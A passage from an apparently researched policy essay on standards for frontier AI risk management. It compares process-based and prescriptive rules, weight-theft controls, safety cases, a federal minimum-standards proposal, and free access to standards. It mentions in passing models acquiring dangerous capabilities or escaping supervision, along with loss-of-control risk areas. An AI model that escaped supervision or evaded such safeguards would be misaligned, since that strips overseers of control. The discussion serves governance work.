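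In some respects the frameworks go further than the general standards. Under Microsoft's, testers check quickly for early signs of a dangerous capability and do a deeper assessment if any appear. Ziosi and colleagues rarely found such triggers in the general standards. Under Google's, testers give a model extra software tools so that the results reflect what users could build with it. Several frameworks include channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't explicitly address. These frameworks also describe safeguards specific to AI, such as filters against misuse and release in stages. By comparison, INCITS's *Information technology* (2023), the catalogue entry for the American edition of ISO/IEC 23894, describes guidance that any organisation can customise.

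Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the strengths of both. Top management would hold ultimate responsibility, and a separate body would oversee it. A developer would have to:

- define what it means by risk, and explain how its search would find new dangers as well as known ones;
- justify each threshold and relate it to the likelihood and severity of harm;
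- use several methods of analysis and explain how it combines their results;
- fix the possible decisions in advance, and evaluate the risk both before and after adding safeguards;
- state what risk remains, and how it weighed that risk against the benefits if it did so;
- specify when outside experts take part, and protect staff who report violations.

An assessor could check most of this from records. If the developer of the chatbot followed these recommendations, it would have to show how a test score led to the judgement "unlikely". That would improve on ISO/IEC 42001, which lets the developer reach that judgement by its own method. But the recommendations don't specify how much risk is too much, so a company can justify a high threshold as well as a low one.

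### INCITS 594

INCITS 594, an American project, may put some of these ideas into a formal standard. It is to be a framework for every stage of managing the unique risks of frontier AI, with cyber and biological threats as the leading examples. On May 29, 2026, ANSI's *Registration Is Open* (2026) described the project as newly approved. On June 16, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, universities and civil society to take part.

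The project seems to have been at an early stage in the summer of 2026. The programme for a July panel, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), refers to a "newly approved framework", but INCITS had approved the project, not a finished text. The designation in the June invitation still had a placeholder for the year of publication, and ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), a July 31 account of the event, mentions no draft or vote.

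According to the same programme, the framework draws on the risk management processes that leading developers have published, which gives the committee concrete material to start from. But if INCITS 594 only summarises the existing frameworks, it will mainly affect companies that have none, as Cihon's objection implies. It would place new demands on the leading developers if it included the Oxford recommendations on justifying thresholds and searching for new risks.

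The July panel also discussed how capability thresholds can stand in for data that doesn't exist yet, as can threat modelling, in which analysts work out step by step how someone could cause harm. Aviation investigators have counted crashes over a billion flight hours, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

### The European risk-management standard

In Europe, JTC 21 is responsible for a draft risk-management standard, prEN 18228, which Gealy co-edits, according to Z/Yen. It will support Article 9 of the AI Act, which applies to AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices. General-purpose models fall under the code of practice instead.

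Article 9 determines most of what the standard must cover. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also adopt measures to address them, test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and revise the assessment with data from use. These steps resemble those of ISO/IEC 42001, but they apply to each high-risk system, so a company can't exclude one of these systems by defining a narrow scope.

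The AI Act also defines risk differently from ISO 31000, which defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under ISO 31000, a developer whose objective is growth would count a lawsuit after an attack as a risk. The Act, like ISO 14971 on medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the developer must assess the attack itself.

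Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify a level. Pouget and Zuhdi reported in 2024 that the people writing standards at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set one for fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed that such decisions belong to the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission could set the levels. It could, for example, require an investigation when protected groups' scores in a job evaluation system differ by 20 percent, and set a much lower limit for access to medical care.

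European product law sometimes settles such matters in detail. The Commission's specification for HIV diagnostic tests prescribes the number of experiments, the metrics and the thresholds a test must exceed. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute the vagueness of AI standards largely to the technology. Engineers can check conventional software piece by piece, but they have to judge a machine learning system mostly by how it behaves in tests, and it may behave differently in a new situation. This is one reason so many AI standards deal with governance and documentation.

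### Evidence from older fields

Legal scholars had studied process-level rules long before anyone applied them to AI. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called them "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article of that title. A government can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear, and management-based rules apply at the planning stage. Their examples included food safety, chemical plant safety and a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. They argued that such rules are most useful where firms differ widely and regulators struggle to measure results, and that how well the rules work depends heavily on how closely a firm's interests match the public's. The article uses analysis and case studies to explain how the approach could work, but it doesn't measure the average effect.

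In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied laws in fourteen American states that required manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, without prescribing a technology or a target. She used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those under such laws with those elsewhere. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. The effect lasted about six years.

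This is the best evidence here for process-level rules, because the laws applied to whole classes of plants, not just volunteers. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the decline may reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases. They also faced public scrutiny of their figures and could often save money on chemicals. The fading effect suggests that planning turned up the easy improvements first and achieved less after that.

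*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined companies that adopted ISO 9001, a voluntary standard for quality management systems with the same kind of audits and reviews as ISO/IEC 42001. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster than those of similar companies without the standard. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies chose to adopt the standard. The small change in injuries is the more relevant result for AI safety, because ISO 9001 was designed to satisfy customers and did little to reduce a harm it didn't specifically address.

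Some firms adopt a standard mainly for the certificate. Olivier Boiral examined nine certified organisations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), and found that adoption of the environmental management standard was largely ceremonial, with the documents only loosely connected to daily work. Nine cases are too few to establish how common this is. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed Chinese firms that all held ISO 9000 certificates, and found that they put the standard into practice to very different degrees, so a buyer could learn fairly little from the certificate alone. Firms took the standard more seriously when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish failures.

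A frontier developer's customers can easily notice when a chatbot is slow or unreliable, but they can't see whether the company searched seriously for ways its model could help a terrorist. Most of the people at risk also aren't its customers. The commercial pressure that made certification meaningful for some Chinese manufacturers is therefore likely to be weak here, and pressure would have to come from someone other than customers.

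### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A company can carry out every step of ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a dangerous system. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that its chatbot contributes to a mass killing. Its own risk criteria allow this, a manager accepts the remaining risk, and the auditor finds the records complete. If ten companies do the same and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one chatbot contributes to a mass killing is about one in a hundred each year. Each company is within the limit it set for itself, but nobody outside the companies has agreed to the combined risk.

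The texts of the standards support this objection. Pouget and Zuhdi found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's own risk management framework all call for an organisation to set criteria for acceptable risk but give no meaningful guidance on how to do so. Frontier developers' frameworks do set thresholds but seldom justify them. The studies of certification also found that some companies don't take even their own procedures seriously.

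Defenders of process-level standards reply that only a process can address a danger nobody has learned to test for. Food safety offers a precedent. When Pillsbury made food for astronauts in the 1960s, it found that testing enough of each batch to be confident of its safety would use up most of the food. Instead, it examined each stage of production and controlled the points where contamination could enter. This approach became the basis of modern food safety rules. A frontier developer can similarly look for the stages at which a model might acquire a dangerous capability or escape supervision, before it has a reliable test for either.

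But Pillsbury's engineers knew in general what they were looking for, because microbiologists had long understood how food makes people ill. Other industries search for hazards with methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored how well such methods work for frontier AI. The older studies don't settle the question either, because Bennear counted pounds of chemicals and Levine and Toffel counted injuries, which are both familiar and measurable. Bennear's results show that firms ordered to look for improvements often find some, but not that a company would find a danger nobody had thought of.

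The objection therefore has more evidence behind it than the reply. But it applies to letting the company set the limit, and a process-level standard could take the limit from another source. ARI wants the federal government to hold developers' frameworks to minimum standards. An aviation-style limit would be hard to apply because a developer's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, advised NIST against making a model's release depend on comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. It favoured a broader approach that could include capability thresholds together with adequate safeguards.

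Tests may be inconclusive even when an outside body sets the capability threshold. Anthropic's 2025 framework provided for further assessment when the company couldn't demonstrate that a model was below a threshold. A standard could go further and require the developer to apply all the safeguards for a model above the threshold until evidence shows that the model is below it. A company that failed to test for a listed danger would then still have to apply the safeguards.

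## Choosing between the two levels and combining them

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring. To prevent this, a standards body could require specific measures, such as keeping the weights off laptops, or a specific result, such as a team of hired attackers failing to copy them. Or it could require the developer to assess and manage the risk.

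### A rule from regulatory theory

Coglianese and Lazer, whose 2003 article recommended process-level rules for some industries, also worked out when regulators should prescribe a measure or a result instead. The choice depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure the results that matter to the public, and on whether most of the regulated firms work in similar ways and use technology that changes slowly.

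| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike | Prescribe a measure or a result | Prescribe a measure |
| Firms differ or change quickly | Prescribe a result | Prescribe a process |

Coglianese and Lazer offer a guide to choosing a type of rule, other things being equal. When firms are alike, a regulator can find one good method and order them all to adopt it. When results are easy to measure, it can set a target and let each firm decide how to meet it. When neither condition holds, the firms know much more than the regulator about what would work, and a process-level rule makes them use that knowledge.

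A regulator doesn't have to measure harm directly if it has a good proxy. For example, it can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the plant's inputs. AI safety tests are also proxies, so they justify prescribing a result only if their scores track harm in actual use.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this theory to AI, and three of their examples fall in different cells of the table:

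- A user asks a chatbot how to harm himself. The danger is specific and there is an accepted response, so a rule could require every chatbot to provide information about a crisis hotline.
- An AI-assisted brake may fail to stop a car. Manufacturers can design such brakes in many ways, but a regulator can measure how well they work with the standard test for any braking system.
- A general-purpose model may cause harm in uses that its developer never thought of. No single measure or test covers them all, so the developer has to keep looking.

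Coglianese and Crum conclude that regulators should rely mainly on process-level rules for AI and use prescriptive rules for particular problems. They point out that a prescriptive rule banning the use of race as a variable can fail, because a model may still learn to use postcodes to discriminate by race.

Their argument relies on the great variety of AI, from film recommendations to self-driving cars. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they train broadly similar models in similar data centres, so prescribed measures are more practical for them than for AI as a whole. However, their technology changes very quickly, so they meet only half of the definition of "alike".

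Weight theft doesn't fit neatly into one cell. Success in preventing it is hard to measure, since a skilled thief may leave no trace, and one team's failure to break in doesn't prove that a better team would fail. Some basic precautions suit every developer, but the right measures against a foreign intelligence service depend on the developer's building, hardware and staff.

### The weights example as a list of controls

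A committee could start with basic precautions. An online tool from RAND, an American research organisation, lists controls such as storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices and isolating that storage from outside access. Suppose the committee adds a third control, requiring two employees to approve any transfer of the weights.

An assessor can check such a list item by item. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors procedures for doing this with a larger catalogue of AI controls. A developer fails if a researcher keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop, however good its policies are, so the list stops a criminal who relies on carelessness.

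Now suppose the attacker improves and bribes a technician at the company that maintains the servers, who installs altered software and copies the weights. All three controls are still in place, and the developer would pass its next audit. The committee could add a control on maintenance, but there are many other routes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular of RAND's 2024 report of the same name, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

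A thief can also switch from stealing weights to stealing algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model. A later RAND report identifies 44 ways to attack these insights. According to the report, they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread around an organisation. A list written for weight files does little to protect ideas that researchers carry in their heads.

### The weights example as a management process

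The committee could instead require the developer to identify likely attackers, work out how each could reach the weights, choose and test controls, and repeat the exercise every quarter. NIST's preliminary draft of cybersecurity guidance could help with this. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the draft sets flexible outcomes so that organisations with new or mature security programmes can use it.

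A careful review would probably identify the maintenance company as a weak point. The process can also cover what happens after a theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends response plans for weight theft that account for a long recovery and for intruders who remain undetected for long periods.

Under a process-level standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, managers could accept the risk of an intelligence service stealing model weights because defending against it costs too much. A careless developer could even leave weights on laptops until its next review.

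Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain why a firm may do too little. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's own net gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. Without a rule, the firm plans only if the expected gain E(M) exceeds C, and then acts only if M is positive.

Suppose a security review costs $1 million, and the company sees a one-in-ten chance that the review will reveal an improvement worth $5 million to the company. The expected gain is $0.5 million, so the company skips the review. A rule that requires only the review would be enough for improvements that pay for themselves, because the company will want to make them once it knows about them. Defences against a state, however, may well cost the company more than it gains from them, even if the public would gain far more than they cost. In that case, the standard has to require action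 as well as planning.

The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required only planning. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging for cheap security improvements, but the facilities could choose projects that saved them money, and expensive defences against spies are unlikely to save money.

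Requiring firms to do what their plans recommend, without also requiring them to plan, can backfire because it gives them a reason not to plan or to hide what they find. Similarly, if a dangerous test result led to expensive safeguards, a frontier developer would have a reason to avoid testing unless the standard also required the test.

### Ease of audit and room to adapt

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and compares outcome-based standards with process-based ones. Outcome-based standards leave companies free to find new solutions, but they can be hard to audit and companies may game them. Process-based standards make it easier to verify that a company followed the procedure, but compliance can become superficial.

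Anyone with access to a model can rerun a test, but outcomes are still hard to audit because it is difficult to decide whether the test measures something as broad as safety or fairness. Process audits, such as those against ISO/IEC 42001, have a similar limit. A list of prescribed measures is the easiest to audit but leaves the least room to adapt.

Most standards fall somewhere between the process level and the object level. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University quotes Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, who treat design and performance requirements as the ends of a spectrum, depending on how much discretion the firm has. Schiff notes that many standards combine procedures with measurable performance. For example, the ISO/IEC reports on robustness testing and bias assessment contain expectations about performance but often no precise thresholds.

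A committee can use this spectrum when it drafts a control. "Two employees must approve any transfer" prescribes an arrangement. "No single employee may be able to copy the weights" leaves the arrangement open, and an assessor can still check it by asking an employee with the widest access to try. The second wording also rules out an approval system that one employee can bypass, which the first does not.

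### Layers and triggers

In the layered design that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, an assessor could also ask for the developer's record of its search for routes not on the list and of what it did about those it found. A developer with a perfect score on the list but no such record would fail.

This deals with complacency, but it doesn't settle when a finding from the process should lead to stricter controls. A trigger, like the if-then rules in developers' safety frameworks, can settle that by bringing a set of requirements into force after a specified event, such as a test result.

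RAND's 2024 report is a starting point for the weights example. It defines five security levels, each with a benchmark set of measures, meant to protect against increasingly capable attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. In its later report, RAND describes the framework as descriptive rather than prescriptive, so a standards body would have to add a rule for who needs which level.

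The third version of the standard could therefore list controls for each level and require quarterly threat reviews, regular attacks by a hired team, and tests of what the model can do. If a test shows that the model could substantially help with a major cyber-attack, the developer must move up a level by a fixed date. If the hired team gets through, the developer must close the route the team used and report it to the committee. In either case, the developer may not release the model or copy the weights to another site until it has taken the required steps.

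Either the review or the hired team might find the bribed-technician route before a thief does. If so, the developer has to act, and the committee can add a control for everyone else. The laptop rule applies throughout, so the developer can't neglect the basics while it studies more exotic threats.

The main weakness of this version is timing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls for level 5, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit effort behind the document, aims to make this level achievable by 2028 or 2029 and wants developers to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to. The standard's first version has 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because developers have to plan these years ahead.

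Some of the necessary technology may not exist when a trigger is reached. Covering the 2024 report, SecurityWeek quoted RAND's view that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". It added that some measures could take five years to put in place.

If a secure facility takes three years to build and the trigger is a test on a finished model, the weights would be exposed for three years unless the developer deleted them or locked them away unused. A standard could use an earlier trigger for construction, such as a forecast that the next generation of models will cross the threshold, and keep the test result as the trigger for the six-month switch. If the forecast is wrong, the developer will have paid for a building it doesn't yet need, but that seems better than building too late and leaving the weights exposed.

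A trigger that depends on known attacks may come too late or never. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the strongest attackers have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, so a developer's threat review may not notice when those attackers improve. A model's own capabilities are a better basis for the trigger, because the developer can test them and they largely determine how much a thief would want the model.

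The level 5 document is an overlay, meaning it adapts and adds to an existing catalogue of security controls, in this case NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends overlays or similar profiles as the main way to standardise data-centre security for AI. They let a specialised group revise the parts that concern AI without reopening the rest.

### What experts thought could be standardised

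A single committee may not be suited to writing all these layers. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including standards writers, people at competing organisations, and people in government and business who use standards. Their case study was fairness in language models.

Interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help. Some thought standards bodies could give technical guidance on bias as long as they did not prescribe an ethical position. One ISO/IEC report does this by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. Researchers also have several established methods for reducing bias in older systems that sort people, such as job applicants, into categories. Interviewees worried that a certificate for a constantly changing model would soon lose its value, and suggested that certifying the organisation might work better.

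Many interviewees doubted that a standards body could settle what counts as fair. Under the American four-fifths rule, it is a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. A chatbot may have no selection rate to compare, because it produces text instead of accepting or rejecting people.

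Fairness is an especially hard case because people disagree about the goal, and Roberts and Ziosi, who sought a wide range of opinions, do not claim that it represents every problem in AI. Almost everyone agrees that developers should protect their model weights from theft, so a security committee would have fewer arguments about values. But it would face the same rapid technical change, another of the interviewees' main concerns.

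Roberts and Ziosi recommend that established bodies such as ISO write higher-level standards, including process standards, on "trailing-edge" issues that experts already understand fairly well. They recommend that faster organisations, such as MLCommons and the government AI institutes, write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues in partnership with the established bodies.

They considered letting new organisations replace the old ones, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards, but rejected this because internet protocols are network standards, in Cihon's terms, while safety standards need outside pressure to be adopted. The established bodies' links to governments and certification schemes could supply some of that pressure.

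Under this arrangement, ISO might write the requirement for threat reviews, and a group like the SL5 Task Force might maintain the controls. The body that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would be better suited to maintaining the controls than to writing the requirement. The arrangement doesn't settle who should write the trigger. Writing it requires technical knowledge and also determines when a company has to spend a great deal of money or delay a release, so the job can't simply go to whichever group works fastest.

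### When experts agree on no test

Sometimes a committee can't agree on any test that would show a system to be safe. It could leave the subject out of the standard, which lets developers do as they like, or write the standard so that such a system can't comply. If the law made compliance compulsory, the second option would keep the system off the market. That is reasonable for an obviously uncontrollable system but hard to justify when experts are merely uncertain.

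A third possibility is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases. The committee would need to agree on what a good argument must contain and who judges it, but not on a single test.

A developer might claim that no criminal group could copy its model's weights over the next six months. It would divide this into smaller claims: that every copy is on a known server, that no employee can export one alone, and that the maintenance company can't change the software unnoticed. It would give evidence for each, such as access logs or the results of an attack it hired people to attempt, and state its assumptions. It should also say what would invalidate the argument, such as a new way to break the encryption. An assessor then looks for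 the weakest claim.

When the attacker improves, a safety case at least shows which assumption has failed, which a list of controls would not. If a state service becomes interested in the model, a claim that covers only criminal groups is no longer enough, and the developer has to make a stronger argument or stop using the model until it can.

In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation, but people outside a project can more easily notice this kind of gap.

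The problem with a safety case is that the developer writes it and chooses the evidence. A long, well-organised argument can persuade an assessor who doesn't know enough to challenge it. Experts who disagree about which evidence would prove safety will probably also disagree about whether a given case succeeds. They will have more facts to argue about, because a safety case concerns a particular system rather than a general test, but someone will still have to decide whether the case is good enough.

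### Federal minimum standards for developers' frameworks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to make that decision. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that each covered developer would still write its own safety framework, but the framework would have to meet binding federal standards. The plan would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

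Each framework would cover five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. In each area the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why its methods are sufficient, which is close to a safety case. The developer would also set thresholds, expressed as model behaviour or test results, at which it must respond. It would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would halt until they resolved the dispute.

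This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which has the best access to the evidence and would have good reason to produce it. It also gives the regulator a lot of power, since the regulator could stop a project by raising a doubt. ARI proposes court review for emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, but doesn't explain how ordinary disputes would be resolved.

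The regulator would revise the minimum standards on a fixed schedule, using developers' practices, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and the findings of government examiners. It could require safeguards beyond current industry practice. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all the others in the next revision. This partly answers Cihon's objection that standards rarely change what leading developers do, because a company that leads in one area may lag in another. This approach might also encourage a developer to demonstrate a safeguard that its rivals would find expensive to copy.

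ARI would not allow revisions to lower the level of safety, but the regulator could relax a technical requirement if better methods made it unnecessary. For example, if new hardware kept weights encrypted even while the model was running, the regulator might drop the rule requiring two approvals. It would first have to judge that the weights were at least as safe from theft as before, and there is no easy way to measure that.

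Examiners would check separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit largely omits the second check. If the federal standards covered weight theft, a developer that had decided to ignore foreign intelligence services could pass the first check and fail the second. ARI's five areas don't include weight theft, though the regulator could add new areas. The blueprint also leaves the content of the minimum standards to the regulator, including how much protection is enough.

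## Open access to standards and how to pay for them

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung wanted an AI standards body to publish its standards for free, because people outside AI companies can criticise a requirement only if they can read it. ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards and, as Fort explains, get part of their income from the royalties. Employers usually pay the engineers who write the drafts, but the body needs its own staff to organise meetings, edit texts and run ballots. Copyright lets the body charge readers for this work, because nobody else may sell or post copies.

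A small firm that wants to follow ISO/IEC 42001 also needs ISO/IEC 22989, which defines its terms. It will probably also want ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk, ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO 31000 on general risk management. At an illustrative $200 each, in line with the prices that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, the five texts would cost $1,000 for one reader. The total would be lower if some of them were among the joint standards that ISO and IEC already give away.

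A frontier developer can easily pay $1,000, and even a small firm will spend far more on following the standard than on buying it. The price matters more to people who earn nothing from the standard. An academic who wanted to compare forty AI standards at $200 each would pay $8,000, and a journalist checking one company's claim might decide not to buy the standard.

### The European rulings

Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal (case C-588/21 P). According to *Is it really all about the money*, a journal article on the ruling, the Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law once legislation incorporates them, so people should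 get them free of charge.

The Court left the copyright question open. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024) welcomed this because the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed denying harmonised standards any copyright. Readers may therefore obtain the text but can't assume a right to republish or translate it. This gives O'Keefe and colleagues only part of what they asked for, because they wanted standards in several languages.

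The ruling also concerned documents that the Commission holds, and the Commission doesn't hold everything. According to a European Commission (2025) reply, another applicant asked for a review in July 2024 after the Commission missed its deadline. In November the Commission pointed to a web page where users can obtain the standards after logging in with an EU account. For one standard on environmental labels, it had only the cover and foreword in English.

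ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024, because many European standards reproduce international ones. According to *Case T-631/24* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, they argue that the Commission should have consulted them before disclosing their texts. They also argue that it never assessed whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international standards, or whether disclosure would harm international relations. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, reported that the litigation was continuing and that nobody had provided a harmonised standard based on ISO or IEC standards for official citation since March 2024. The same dispute could delay a European AI standard that copied an ISO/IEC text, which gives JTC 21 a reason to write its own.

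The Court went further in a case about cigarettes, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026). An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and names ISO standards for measuring them. The Court held that access to those standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". Its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must pay for free access when its legislation uses international standards to impose obligations that protect interests such as health.

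A Dutch anti-smoking foundation had brought the original complaint. A court in Rotterdam agreed that the ISO method was unrealistic because it doesn't take enough account of smokers covering part of the filter. An AI safety test could easily have the same kind of flaw, for instance if its harness were much weaker than the tools real users have. Outsiders can find such a flaw only if they can read the method. However, the Court of Justice also held that the foundation couldn't insist on a different method.

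The cigarette ruling again left copyright undecided, as CEN and CENELEC (2026) pointed out, and it didn't set a price for the EU to pay. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, thought that ISO might have to open many of its standards. CEN and CENELEC, however, believe that their existing arrangements comply, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*. National standards bodies set up access platforms after the 2024 ruling.

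The Commission has since proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would write the rulings into law and put standards developed under EU law in free online repositories, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. An AI standards body might qualify, and if it already published its standards for free, it would avoid the dispute over access.

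### The American rulings

American courts have addressed open access to standards through copyright law. Three standards organisations, led by ASTM, sued the non-profit Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that governments had incorporated by reference into law. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent.

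The court didn't decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. The ruling also doesn't cover purely voluntary standards, and it protects copies of the edition the law names. If a committee revised an AI standard every year and the regulation still cited the first edition, the old text would be free, but the current one could stay behind a paywall.

A later case involved commercial copying. UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, posted ASTM standards that those codes refer to. ASTM asked a federal trial court in Pennsylvania to stop UpCodes while the case continued. The court refused in October 2024, finding that UpCodes's fair use defence would probably succeed, and ASTM appealed. The refusal is provisional, but it suggests that charging for a service doesn't automatically rule out fair use.

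Standards organisations have also turned to Congress. The Pro Codes Act would let them keep their copyright in standards incorporated into law if they made the texts free for the public to read online. The bill won a majority in the House of Representatives in July 2024 but fell short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Under the bill, a critic could read an incorporated AI standard on its publisher's website, but Public.Resource.Org might no longer be able to offer a searchable copy. CEN and CENELEC (2025) similarly accept free reading of harmonised standards, provided that the standards remain under copyright.

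### What the standards bodies stand to lose

Standards bodies mainly argue that free access removes the income that pays for their work. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that even the applicants' lawyers expected the first European ruling to stop national bodies from selling these standards and to require a "full reset" of the system. IBF Solutions adds that the lost income would probably affect the technical committees, and that European standards might diverge from international ones if the international ones still cost money. Orgalim, which represents European technology industries, asks for a financially viable solution on access.

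This is a reasonable worry, but its size is uncertain. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile* reports that the Commission's proposal would make harmonised standards free. These are about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards, or 14 percent. Their share of sales is probably higher, because manufacturers buy the standards that help them comply with the law. In the ASTM case, the appeals court noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for fifteen years and that the plaintiffs couldn't produce an economic analysis showing harm. ASTM's sales had risen. However, an official free repository would compete with sales much more directly than an activist's website did.

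A new AI standards body, by contrast, has no sales to lose, only a handful of standards to sell, and few potential buyers. Suppose twenty companies each bought fifty copies of its main standard at $200. The body would earn $200,000, which might pay one or two specialists for a year. After that, it would have to sell new editions, which would give it a financial reason to revise the standard whether or not it needed revising. Charging for standards would also shut out many of the people who might find mistakes in them.

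### Who pays when the text is free

Several organisations already publish for free. They differ in where the money comes from.

| Organisation | What it publishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Internet protocols | The Internet Society, sponsors and people who attend meetings |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Web standards | Mainly members, with higher dues for larger companies |
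| ETSI | European telecoms standards and some on AI security | Mainly members, with some European public money |
| NIST | Guidance and measurement methods | US taxpayers |
| Joint Development Foundation | Specifications from groups that set up a project there | The companies behind each project |

The IETF's funding arrangement is hard to copy. The Internet Society, which helps fund the IETF, gets much of its income from the registry for .org web addresses, so people who register those addresses indirectly support internet standards. AI standards have no comparable source of money yet, although a government could create one by charging AI developers a fee.

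Public funding keeps companies from buying influence, and Fort argues that government AI institutes could widen access to standards because they don't depend on royalties. But a legislature can cut an agency's budget or change its priorities, and the agency is part of only one country's government.

Membership dues are the easiest money to raise for an AI standards body, since the frontier developers are rich and few, but dues also shift influence towards the members. In ETSI's weighted votes, members that contribute more have more votes. Even where votes are equal, a body that depends on five companies for most of its budget will hesitate to adopt a rule that two of them might leave over. Selling standards has the advantage that no single buyer provides much of the revenue.

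In a comment on O'Keefe and colleagues' post, Cihon suggested the Joint Development Foundation as a possible home for an AI safety body. The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation family, gives companies a ready-made legal structure for writing specifications together and can submit the finished ones to ISO and IEC. The specification from its SPDX project, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an international standard in 2021, and the project still publishes it for free. An AI safety body could gain ISO's recognition this way without giving up open access. But it would need money from outside the companies if it wanted to require more of them than they already do.

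### What a safety standard can't publish

Free publication has a drawback in AI safety that it doesn't have for toys or cigarettes, because a developer can train a model on published test questions.

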